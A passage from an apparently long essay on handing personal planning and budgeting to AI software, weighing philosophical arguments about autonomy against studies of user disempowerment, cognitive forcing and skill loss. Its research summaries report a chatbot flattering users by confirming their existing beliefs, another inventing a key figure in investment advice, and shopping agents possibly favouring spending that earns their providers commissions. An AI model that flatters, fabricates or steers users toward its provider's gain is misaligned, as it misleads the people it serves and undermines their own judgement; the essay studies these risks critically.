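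A planner that works well can make those records less useful. When Ruth chose her evenings, her calendar was evidence of her tastes. After a year in which the planner chose most of them, the calendar mainly reflects the planner's estimates of what she likes. She may cancel the evenings she can't stand, but accepting the rest doesn't show that she would have picked them. Both she and the software then have less to learn from, so her tastes may change and the planner's estimates may go out of date without either detecting it.

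### Being predicted and knowing oneself

A planner can accurately predict what Ruth will enjoy without her learning anything about herself. Suppose it works out that she enjoys dinners with one or two friends and finds larger groups tiring, and it starts declining invitations to larger dinners without telling her. Her evenings improve, but she may still believe that she loves a crowd.

The planner could tell her that she had left most large dinners early, and she might agree after comparing this with her memory of those evenings. She would then have an accurate belief about what she likes, and it wouldn't matter much that software had prompted it. But she might also accept a false claim because it sounds plausible, and Adomavicius and colleagues' experiments suggest that hearing a prediction could influence how she rates the next dinner. Her agreement is therefore weak evidence that the planner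 was right.

Ruth could check this better by writing down how much she expects to enjoy an evening before she sees the planner's prediction, then recording how it went before she looks at either number. Over twenty or thirty evenings, she could find out where her judgement is better or worse than the planner's. She would need to include some evenings the planner wouldn't have chosen, because otherwise the check couldn't reveal what it was wrong to leave out.

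Ruth needs this knowledge most for decisions that she can't hand over or that are unlike any in her records. If her sister asks whether she would be happy living in Milan, the planner can show her how often she has seen her friends this year. She still has to judge how much she would miss them, which is harder if she has seldom had to decide whether to see them.

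## Whether the plan is still the person's own

Suppose Ruth lets software plan a year for her, and in December she agrees that it went better than any year she had planned herself. She saw her friends as often as she wanted, improved her Italian and saved more. She also checked the totals regularly, so she knows where her money went and could still write a budget if she had to. Some philosophers would say she has still lost something, because she didn't decide how to spend the year.

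### Why a good plan could still be a loss

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave three objections to following a custom merely because other people do. Other people's experience may be narrow, or they may have drawn the wrong lessons from it. Their lessons may be sound but wrong for the person following them. And even if the custom suits that person, following it this way involves no choice, so it gives no practice in working out or wanting what is best.

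Good planning software mostly avoids the first two objections, since it can work from Ruth's own records instead of what people in her position usually do, but the third still applies. Mill listed the abilities people need to choose their own plan of life, including observation, judgement and the firmness to stick to a decision. An automatic transfer to savings makes even firmness unnecessary. Mill accepted that someone might follow a good path without using any of these abilities, but asked what his "comparative worth as a human being" would then be.

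This argument combines two claims. The first is that people's judgement, like their muscles, weakens if they don't use it, which evidence could test. The second is that it matters what kind of person someone is, as well as how well her life goes. Mill supported the second by imagining machines that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and arguing that exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. But the software isn't replacing Ruth, because she still goes to the dinners and learns the verbs herself, and it has only decided when.

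Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, thinks planning contributes to people's lives in two ways, which Lund University's *2016 Michael Bratman* (2016), a summary of a lecture series, describes as instrumental and constitutive. Ruth should welcome a better way to plan if planning is only a means to her ends, but if it is also part of governing her own life, she can't get that part from somebody else.

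Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, sets two conditions for this kind of self-government. A person's choice at each relevant time has to follow from where she stands on the question, and her choices over time have to connect. If Ruth decides on Sunday to study on Wednesday, she expects to still intend it then. She works out the details to fit what she has already settled, and on Wednesday she studies as a way of following through. Bratman compares this to people acting together, who each intend the others' intentions to play a part in what they do and adjust their own plans to fit.

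He takes an example of failure from Sartre, in which a young man has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and can't rank the two values. If the young man decides to stay and later changes his mind, each choice may reflect something he cares about, but he governs his life over time less fully than if he had kept to his first decision.

On this view, Ruth's timetable can be coherent without her life being self-governed. If she finds out each morning what she is doing that day, the connections between Sunday and Wednesday are in the software, not in her intentions. The Stanford News article *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* reports that Bratman sees people's distress when a plan goes wrong as a sign of how much they need coherent, stable plans. If Ruth feels nothing when the software rearranges her Wednesday, she may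 never have made the plan her own.

But Bratman allows for plans at different levels. A student who switches from criminal law to tort law can keep her overall plan to earn a law degree. Ruth could similarly keep a plan to move to Milan by the end of the year while software decides which evenings she studies.

Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, assesses such tools with a test adapted from the philosopher Joseph Raz. By this test, people are more autonomous when they are better able to choose how to pursue their goals, have a wider range of adequate options, and are freer from interference and manipulation. Danaher expects little damage to the first, because using the tools requires having goals. The tools can narrow people's options, as Google Maps does when it highlights a single route, but they can also make an overwhelming list manageable. He worries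 most about interference.

One of Danaher's concerns is hypernudging, Karen Yeung's term for steering people with prompts and defaults that software keeps adjusting to each individual. The other is micro-domination, an idea Tom O'Shea introduced to describe the situation of disabled people who depend on others to help them get up, eat and go out. Each decision that a carer imposes on them is too small to contest in court, but together the decisions have a major effect on their lives. Danaher thinks that people who use software for many small choices could end up in a similar position. This kind of power can be domination even if no one misuses it, so the idea can explain how Ruth might be worse off with a planner that always chooses well. The comparison is limited, though, because Ruth can delete the app, while many people who need help getting out of bed can't do without a carer.

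Danaher takes seriously the reply that people have never planned their lives free of outside influence. For example, the Catholic Church once shaped the choices of many Europeans from dawn to dusk. He still thinks software may differ in scale and speed, because people can often spot pressure from other people in time to resist it. In *The Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), Danaher had found no decisive objection to using assistants, but some legitimate concerns.

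### Applying the argument to Ruth's year

The argument that Ruth has lost something needs two premises:

1. It is good for people to direct their own lives, apart from the results.
2. Ruth directs her life less when software plans her year.

The first is hard to combine with the claim that the software's plan was better by her own standards. If Ruth cares about directing her life, her standards already include it, and a year she didn't plan is worth less by those standards. If she doesn't care, a follower of Mill has to say that she has lost something she doesn't miss. That can happen, since a man with no friends may be missing out even if he is content. But it is a weak reason for Ruth to spend her Sundays on timetables. Mill was also writing about whole plans of life, and few people think less of a friend who lets her sister plan a holiday.

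Whether the second premise is true depends on what she handed over. Suppose that in January she told the software she wanted to be ready to move to Milan by December, see her closest friends every week and keep Sundays free. She read its proposals and changed some. In that case, she directed most of her year. If she instead typed "plan me a good year" and accepted everything, her old records and the designers' assumptions determined what counted as good, even if the calendar came out the same.

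Schiller and colleagues discuss a standard under which users should be able to recognise an assistant's actions as ones they would or could have taken themselves. Both versions of Ruth's year could meet it, although she chose the goals in only one. She seems to lose little if she chooses the goals and leaves the timetable to software, but more if the software also picks the goals, even if they suit her well.

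### Choosing to be bound

One could object that Ruth was directing her life when she chose to delegate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) that full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself.

Schelling wrote about people who behave as if two selves took turns in command. One wants to smoke, and the other wants the person never to smoke, even when the first is in charge. He used the example of a hotel room to distinguish this from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who knows he will want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure his room has a television, but if he wishes he wouldn't, he asks for a room without one. Schelling said he would even pay extra for a room with the television disconnected.

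Most of what Ruth wants in a week doesn't conflict. She wants company on Friday and quiet on Sunday, and a planner can schedule both. Saving is different, because on Sunday she wants to stop herself from spending money that she will want to spend on Saturday night. Her automatic transfer is a mild form of precommitment, which means arranging things now to prevent or discourage a later choice.

Danaher counts precommitment as a gain in autonomy. He wrote his chapter using software that blocked distractions, and he treats weakness of will as another kind of interference. Bratman, however, thinks that when Ulysses tied himself to the mast so that the Sirens' song couldn't lure him away, he managed himself successfully but wasn't governing himself while the ropes held him.

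Ruth's transfer is closer to self-government than the ropes are, because she can cancel it from her phone. If she still thinks on payday that saving $500 is right, the transfer carries out her decision. It becomes more like the ropes if she has changed her mind but never got round to cancelling it.

The law does little to help people bind themselves. In the US, as Schelling described it, a person couldn't legally oblige a weight-loss camp to hold her once she asked to leave. A promise to oneself has no legal force either, since whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. Schelling concluded that he probably couldn't get his bank to test which self was writing a cheque before honouring it. A payment agent could apply a similar rule, for instance by refusing purchases over $100 after midnight. Its designers would then have to decide what it should do when a user tells it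 at one in the morning to drop the rule.

### Which Ruth gives the instructions

Ruth set up the transfer on a Sunday evening, probably because that is when she feels like budgeting. Schelling noticed a similar bias in his own work. He was always awake when he wrote about getting up in the morning, so the self that might prefer bed "goes unrepresented". In a passage from *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), quoted in Postrel's *The Warm Little Boy vs. The Cold Little Boy*, he says that as a boy he resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He took the blanket away while he was warm and had to live with that decision once he was cold.

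Software that asks Ruth what she wants will mostly learn what she wants on Sunday. If it learns from her purchases instead, it will find out more about what she wants on Saturday night. Using both sources doesn't settle which preferences it should follow, because they conflict.

According to Schelling, the philosopher Jon Elster proposed siding with the self that plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, which would always favour Ruth's Sunday self. *The Resolution Game*, an article about resolutions such as having no more than three drinks in an evening, argues that economists already give too much weight to the far-sighted self. Schelling mentioned girls who starve themselves to be thin, and whose mothers have good reason to oppose their self-control. Saving can also go too far. Ruth's Sunday plans might come more from anxiety than from wisdom, and advice to save a great deal, like GPT-5.2's,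 would then reinforce the anxiety.

If Ruth is glad in December that she saved, that may not prove she was right on Sunday. Schelling raised a similar doubt about Captain Ahab, who in an old film of *Moby Dick* begs his sailors not to cauterise the stump of his leg with a hot iron. They hold him down and do it, and afterwards he seems to bear them no grudge. Schelling first thought that in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors, then doubted that his thanks would prove anything. If his other leg also needed burning, he might take back his thanks for fear that they would do it again.

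Ruth's verdict on her year has the same weakness. In December she has the savings and no longer has to turn down dinners to protect them, so she can judge the plan better even if she would have judged it worse on most Saturdays. Schelling concluded that he could not weigh Ahab's pain against Ahab's life and was simply taking sides. Ruth's approval would mean more if she had also confirmed the rule on a few Saturday nights.

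### When the measure replaces the goal

A planner needs some way to measure progress, and people can start to care more about the measure than about what it stands for. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

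His definition of value capture has three parts. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings offer a simpler version, often a number. That version then comes to dominate her reasoning without her adjusting it to her own situation. Merely using a number isn't value capture. For example, someone could use a step target as a handy stand-in for health for a few months, then drop it if she doesn't feel better.

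Planning software could offer measures such as a savings rate or "focus hours" (working time without interruptions). Suppose Ruth takes home $6,000 a month and saves $600, so her savings rate is 10%. A $300 Italian course would cut it to 5% that month. She is saving partly to move to Milan, and the course might help with that more than another $300 in the bank, but it lowers her savings rate as much as any other $300 purchase would. Similarly, an hour spent helping a new colleague lowers her focus hours even if she considers it one of the best parts of her job.

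Ruth might not notice the change. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values the same way but use the measure to judge how they are doing. Ruth would still say that she cares about good work, but she would rate each week by its focus hours. A planner might have much the same effect on her week even if she didn't care about the number. Nguyen's travellers had to want the steps, but a planner that maximises focus hours can turn the colleague away whatever Ruth thinks. This goes beyond Nguyen's definition, which concerns how people reason.

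People often choose this kind of pressure. They buy Fitbits because they know that a step count will get them to walk, and Ruth may want a savings rate on her phone for the same reason. Nguyen accepts that capture can be voluntary and that its drawbacks are sometimes worth accepting, but he objects to how little control people have over the details. In a passage quoted by the writer Ian Leslie, he compares capture to a software licence, which users can only accept or reject as a whole. A planner that takes instructions in ordinary language may give Ruth more control than a Fitbit would, since she could tell it to count the Italian course as saving if she noticed the problem.

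Nguyen's best evidence is research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on an American magazine's law school rankings. Before the rankings existed, choosing a school often led applicants to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most seemed to care directly about the rankings. Law students' employers and rivals also watched the rankings, so a private number in a budgeting app may have a weaker effect.

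### Signs of disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that people were losing control of their beliefs and choices. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for each problem. They rated the potential for actions that don't fit a user's values as severe when the user handed over many decisions across different parts of life.

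By that standard, Ruth's year could count as severe even if every choice matched her values, because the measure counts people exposed to a risk, whether or not they come to harm.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. Its ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard, because on a four-level scale a rating of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

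Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which Claude could seriously distort a user's beliefs (for instance by confirming a delusion), made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

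Some of the behaviour was close to everyday planning, with the most dependent users asking questions such as whether to shower or eat first. The decisions and actions people handed over most often concerned relationships, followed by careers, and money was also prominent. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. Signs that people had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because someone who regrets a decision may never return to tell the chatbot.

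Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average when they had come to believe something false. People who don't know that a belief is false have no reason to complain about it. The ratings covered whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

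Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, according to the paper. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still find her way with GPS. The loss matters only if she needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Sharma and colleagues are concerned with outcomes, not capacities. By their definition, Ruth lost nothing if her year fitted her values and she still makes up her own mind about what matters, even if she never planned a day of it. Mill would count the abilities she didn't use as a loss.

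### People who feel more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more positive picture, based on what users said. In 2025 the researchers studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. Participants recorded short videos about their use of AI, and the researchers interviewed them at home or at work, usually for about two hours.

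People most often reported feeling better able to shape their own lives. Beacock and colleagues sorted these gains into five kinds: completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people and navigating institutions. Valerie, who works in budgeting in Singapore, said AI freed up time for two-hour lunches with her colleagues. Koh, who was arranging autism support for his son, felt better able to judge the clinicians' expertise.

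These gains seemed to matter more to people than the chatbots' mistakes. Sal, an American medical student, asked for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that the chatbot had invented a key figure. He kept using it as before, saying that it "isn't supposed to be reliable". Many participants also worried about what they might be losing. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask it to do a simple sum and told himself he was getting dumb.

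People with unstable lives reported the largest gains. Angela, who was juggling several jobs after losing a parent, called her chatbot her nutritionist, adviser and big sister. Isaac, who had long felt in control of his life, noticed no gain.

The interviews are good evidence of how these people experienced AI, which transcripts of single conversations can't show, but weak evidence that they really gained control of their lives. Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, and a person can feel more able to do that while pursuing goals somebody else chose for her. They acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory and that interviews can't establish causes. They also recruited daily users, so people who had given up on chatbots were unlikely to take part. Most participants used chatbots rather than agents, which leaves open how people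 feel when software acts for them. Google funded the research and employs several of its authors, and Anthropic employs two of the Claude study's four authors.

Both studies could be describing the same people. In one, a participant called Sarah linked her use of AI to leaving an unfaithful boyfriend. Sharma and colleagues describe users who ended relationships based on Claude's verdicts, and their software might well flag a conversation like hers. To find out whether Sarah gained or lost control, researchers would need to know what she valued before she asked and how she felt about the decision a year later. Neither study followed people in that way.

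### What the provider wants

Danaher points out that tools like planning software belong partly to the companies that keep monitoring and updating them, and that the tools' recommendations may reflect what those companies need.

Commissions create the most direct conflict of interest for an agent that shops. Meta plans to take a cut of transactions through Muse. Suppose the cut is 2%, an invented figure. Meta would earn $10 if Ruth spent $500 through Muse and nothing if she saved the money. The cut might also vary between shops. A $50 present would earn Meta $3 at a shop with a 6% cut and $1 at a shop with a 2% cut.

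None of this shows that Muse favours spending or particular shops. Ruth probably couldn't tell from her own purchases whether it does, because each present might look like a sensible choice. Researchers would have a better chance of finding out if they gave the agent the same request many times and varied only the commission.

Advertising gives companies a reason to learn about people as well as to influence them. Danaher retells the story of Janet Vertesi, a big data expert who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. She had to keep it off social media and avoid paying by card for anything related to it, and her behaviour looked potentially criminal as a result. A planner with access to Ruth's calendar and bank records might infer a pregnancy from one appointment, so she has a strong reason to check whether its provider can use that information for advertising.

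Subscriptions avoid the conflict over commissions but reward companies for keeping people engaged. If a $100-a-month planner teaches Ruth to budget so well that she cancels, its provider loses $1,200 a year. But she is also likely to cancel if the planner wastes her money, so the company has some reason to serve her well. That pressure is weaker when the harm is hard to see, such as a gradual loss of evenings with friends.

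There is better evidence on flattery, though most of it comes from ordinary chatbots. When Claude risked distorting people's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing too readily with what they already thought. Users rated these conversations higher than average, and companies use human feedback in training, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether training might encourage disempowering answers. They used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to choose replies to 360 prompts designed to invite such answers. Picking the highest-scoring replies didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

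The closest evidence on planners comes from a study by Takayanagi and colleagues. Volunteers rated personalised and generic financial advice about equally, even though the personalised advice misled some of them. A company that trained its planner on ratings like these could make it more pleasant without making its plans better. For example, the planner might learn to call Ruth's restaurant spending reasonable and promise her savings of $705 a month. Her bank balance six months later would be a much better test of that plan than her rating on Sunday evening.

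## Ways of dividing the planning between person and software

Ruth can't change how a company trains its planner, but she can choose which parts of the planning to give it. Her choice affects how much time she saves and how often she sees her own spending, practises budgeting or has to decide what she wants.

| Arrangement | What the software saves Ruth | What she still does |
|---|---|---|
| She sets the goals and the software does the rest | Working out the plan and carrying it out | Decides what the plan is for |
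| She drafts a plan before seeing the software's | Searching records and carrying out the plan | Recalls her spending and makes the trade-offs |
| She gives a reason before approving | Working out the plan and carrying it out | Looks for grounds to accept or refuse |
| The software alerts her when life departs from the plan | Keeping watch | Decides whether to change the plan or her behaviour |
| She plans alone every few months | All the planning in between | Practises the whole task |
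| The software teaches her how to plan | Finding a good method | Makes every plan |

### Keeping the goals

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 imagined tasks in nine areas of life. For one task from each area, each person said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

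Across all areas, 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none". People were slightly more divided on personal finance, where 17.0% wanted full automation and 18.7% wanted none. People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, but the link was weak. On five-point scales, each extra point of worry was associated with 0.08 points less desired automation, while each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with 0.47 points more. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of it automated. Using AI may make people want to rely on it more, but they may also have started using it because they disliked the task.

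Wheeler and colleagues conclude from the written answers that people often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept the final say. One person wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The counts are weaker evidence for this than the examples. About a quarter of the answers asked for both assistance and independent action, and only 8.8% explicitly asked to keep review, approval or some other control, though others may have assumed they would have the final say.

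The survey measured what people would prefer, which may differ from what would benefit them. Someone who likes the idea of having the final say might still approve all of the software's suggestions after two weeks.

A person who sets the goals and lets software plan the rest also leaves it more decisions than it seems. If Ruth asks to save $800 next month, someone has to decide whether she spends less on dinners or on clothes. If the software decides, she misses a choice that might have shown her how much she values each.

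### Drafting a plan first

Ruth would have to make that choice if she wrote her own budget before looking at the planner's. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

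| When the AI was wrong | Followed its mistake | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing therefore undid a little under half of the harm from bad advice. But across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, presumably because thinking harder also led them to reject some good suggestions. Both groups did better than people without AI, who scored 42%. The three kinds of forcing did not detectably differ, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

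Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

Drafting a budget may have a benefit that these experiments couldn't detect, because naming an ingredient in a photograph doesn't require anyone to remember anything. Ruth would have to recall her expenses by category, much as the Zambian farmers did with their thumbtacks, and that exercise helped the farmers without any software.

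### Giving a reason before approving

If drafting takes too long, the software could ask Ruth a question about its plan before she approves it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such questions on 214 people. Participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and the rest got no questions.

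People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered what-if questions, but neither group clearly differed from those who got no questions. The result also looks fragile, because when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, people who examined assumptions were less accurate than people who got no questions. They still recommend asking about assumptions, which seems premature. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that chose its questions by user ratings might pick the worse ones.

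Michael Schrage of the MIT Sloan School of Management offers a more ambitious version of this idea. *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* (August 2026) takes up Schelling's picture of a person as several selves who compete for control. An assistant that obeys the latest instruction carries out the wishes of whichever self is typing. Schrage's example is a finance chief who clears a queue of seventeen recommendations after midnight because she is tired and wants to go to bed. He would give such a person three tools.

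The first way is for the person to write a charter at a calm moment, setting out what the agent may do alone, what it should question and when it needs permission. In her charter, Ruth might tell the agent to move her savings on payday, and to show her the dining limit she set whenever she asks to exceed it by more than $50.

The second tool, which Schrage calls Reflective Escrow, applies only to consequential decisions. The agent finishes the work but holds it back until the person revises the instruction. The revision must change an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or the standard for success, not just the wording.

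The third is a ledger that records what the person committed to, what the agent proposed and what happened. Suppose Ruth commits to $450 for dining, the planner proposes $420 and she spends $520. The ledger would show that she spent $70 more than she committed to and $100 more than the planner proposed. It would also record how her changes of mind turned out. If she broke the limit ten times in a year and, months later, was still glad she had done so in eight of those cases, the limit was probably too strict.

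This last feature is the best part of the proposal because it doesn't assume that people were right when they made the plan. Schrage wants people to reverse their decisions when they have learned something, and the ledger is meant to help them tell that apart from drifting. But the charter gets its authority from being written in a reflective mood, away from temptation, so Ruth still writes on Sunday the rules she is meant to follow on Saturday.

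The escrow has a different problem, which is that it requires a change even when the plan is already good. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people who could edit good plans often made them worse. Schrage's sample charter handles this better, since it lets the person record that nothing has changed. It is also easy to invent a reason for a change. For example, someone who wants to go out for dinner can find an assumption to revise.

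Schrage's paper reports no trial of his approach, which a summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where he is a fellow, calls "theoretical". *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a classroom trial that gives some reason to doubt how well open-ended questions work. For a semester, 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students who were told what to fix had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who were only prompted to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best. So "What has changed?" may do little for Ruth by itself, but it might do more if the software also showed her that she had already spent $410 of her $450 by the 18th.

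### Alerts when life departs from the plan

Software can also alert its user only when something departs from the plan. Ruth then doesn't have to keep checking, but she still decides how to respond. Such alerts prompted many French savers to rebalance their portfolios, but those savers received only about one alert a year.

A household budget goes off course much more often. Suppose Ruth has five spending categories, and her spending in each equals its limit on average, with a standard deviation of $60 a month. If the categories vary independently and follow a normal distribution, she would get an alert for any overspending in 97% of months. If the alert required overspending by more than $100 in any category, she would get one in about 22% of months, or two or three times a year. The $100 threshold misses small excesses, but she is more likely to read the alerts.

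Alerts could be especially useful for time, where a bad plan is harder to notice than it is with money. Ruth might have the planner alert her whenever she has gone three weeks without seeing a close friend. She would then have a specific fact to consider as well as a vague loneliness, as long as she didn't start arranging dinners just to avoid the alert.

The alert's content also affects how much Ruth learns. She learns something about herself if it reads "You've spent $560 on dining this month, mostly on work nights," but a "Fix my budget" button may lead to the same correction without her learning anything.

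### Planning alone now and then

People can also keep a skill in use by occasionally planning without the software. The closest evidence comes from trials that test people after taking the tool away.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* varied the penalty for getting help. Its 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order, earning one point for each solved puzzle. During a 20-minute middle phase, some could press a button that revealed where one object belonged, but they lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points per press. They pressed it 6.67 times on average when the penalty was 0.1 points and 3.33 times when it was 0.18.

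After the button was removed, all three groups worked faster than at the start. The number of objects placed correctly per minute had risen by 1.95 among people who never had the button, 1.66 among those who paid the high price and 1.32 among those who paid the low one. This order would be expected if easy help gets in the way of learning, but the differences pass only a lenient statistical test. Accuracy was about the same across the groups.

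People who spent more of their time working before they asked for help improved more. Once this was taken into account, the number of requests made no clear difference. So it might be enough for Ruth to try for ten minutes before she turns to the planner. But participants chose how long to try, and people who choose to work alone can be unusual. In one of the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had a chatbot but said they hadn't used it went on to solve 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for people who never had one. Both groups had practised without help, so the gap probably reflects the kind of person who turns help down.

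Other trials disagree about whether help does any harm:

- Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% and lowered their scores on a later exam without it by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm in the exam.
- In a trial by Barcaui, also described by Fan, 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional means. The chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.
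- *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students who got earlier access to AI did better on their homework. On the exam without AI, they did neither detectably better nor worse.
- *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that AI helped people spot false claims while they were using it. Their accuracy on new items straight after each session declined over four weeks, but they seemed to recover somewhat between sessions.

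The most encouraging result comes from Argentina. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant, then asked them all questions to answer without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than those who had worked alone, and among people with less education, they did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations). Among heavy AI users, those who also put in effort themselves did much better on the later questions. However, these questions were about the same business problem, so people may have remembered what the assistant told them without getting better at solving problems.

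These trials make it plausible that Ruth would keep more of her skill by doing some of the thinking herself. None of them tested people who used a tool most of the time and worked alone at intervals, so they don't show whether four unaided budgets a year would be enough. Even if they weren't, each one would show Ruth whether she can still make a budget without the software.

### Learning a method

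A planner could also teach Ruth how to plan and then let her plan on her own. Falk Lieder's group, which designed the points for to-do lists, has built several tutors of this kind. A computer first searches for a planning method that gives good results without too much thinking, and the tutor then teaches it to people.

Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, tested this with a game about planning an aeroplane's route. Players could pay $1 to reveal the profit or loss from a flight. The final destinations mattered most, so the best method was to check those first, commit to the best one found and then plan a route to it. One group watched ten demonstrations of this method, and another practised ten times alone. In a test without demonstrations, the first group averaged 204 points per round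 and the second 177.

A second game hid a 10% chance of losing 1,500 points on the way to each destination. The computer checked for this loss before setting off and switched destinations if it found one. People who had seen this method demonstrated lost 27 points per round on average, compared with 103 for people who hadn't. The computer gained about 51, so the demonstration closed roughly half the gap between untaught people and the computer.

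A later experiment used a task closer to office work. In *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, Heindrich and Lieder (2024) asked 301 people to choose among five investment projects, using a real case from an Iranian financial institution. Participants could pay for up to five expert opinions. The computer's method was to ask the most reliable expert about the most important criterion and to get a second opinion only on a project with a top score.

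After ten practice rounds with the tutor, people scored 0.33 on a scale where choosing opinions at random scores 0. People who practised without it scored −0.02, and the computer scored 1.17. The tutor gave people a little under a third of the computer's advantage. Most people learned which experts to trust, but very few learned when to ask for the second opinion. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) also found that people learned better methods from a tutor than by practising alone.

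Teaching preserves the most skill of these arrangements but gives up much of the software's advantage, at least after such short lessons. The participants also took their tests straight after training, on tasks where the researchers had defined success. A similar method might help Ruth, for example by teaching her to look for large, rare bills before she divides up the rest of her money, but nobody in these experiments planned a real budget.

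### One budget, two arrangements

Suppose Ruth takes home $6,000 a month. Rent, loan repayments and other fixed costs come to $3,260. She usually spends $670 on groceries, $500 on dining, $450 on transport, $390 on shopping and $130 on subscriptions, which leaves $600 for savings. She wants to save $800 in July, when she also has to pay $360 for car insurance and $300 to attend a friend's wedding. Her bank records show last year's insurance payment but not the wedding. All these numbers are invented.

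In the first arrangement, Ruth asks the planner to save $800. It finds the insurance bill and calculates that she has $1,580 left to spend. It sets limits of $560 for groceries, $300 for dining, $400 for transport, $200 for shopping and $120 for subscriptions. Ruth glances at the total and approves it. The wedding then takes $300 out of her savings, so she saves $500 if she keeps to every limit.

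In the second, Ruth writes a draft before she sees any figures. She allows $600 for groceries, $350 for dining, $450 for transport, $150 for shopping, $130 for subscriptions and $300 for the wedding, which seems to leave $760 for savings. The planner compares the draft with her records and shows that she left out the insurance bill and that her groceries usually cost $70 more than she wrote down. That leaves $330 for savings. She could get closer to $800 by giving up most of her dinners, but she decides she would rather see her friends and start saving more in August. The planner moves the $330 on payday, pays the bills and alerts her if she goes well over a limit.

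| | Approves a finished plan | Drafts first |
|---|---|---|
| How much to save | Ruth decides, before she knows what it will cost her | Ruth decides, after seeing what she would give up |
| What to cut | The planner decides | Ruth decides |
| Her usual spending | She sees it only if she looks it up | She guesses, then sees where she was wrong |
| The insurance bill | The planner includes it and she may not notice | She sees that she forgot it |
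| The wedding | Comes as a surprise to the planner | Ruth includes it |
| Payments and transfers | The planner makes them | The planner makes them |
| Ruth's time | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |

Drafting leaves Ruth better informed and makes the cut in her savings her own decision, though the first arrangement could leave her with $170 more in July. Some of the difference would disappear if the planner included a question about anything unusual happening in July. It could then account for the wedding, but Ruth still wouldn't have chosen between dinners and clothes.

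### Who pays for the friction

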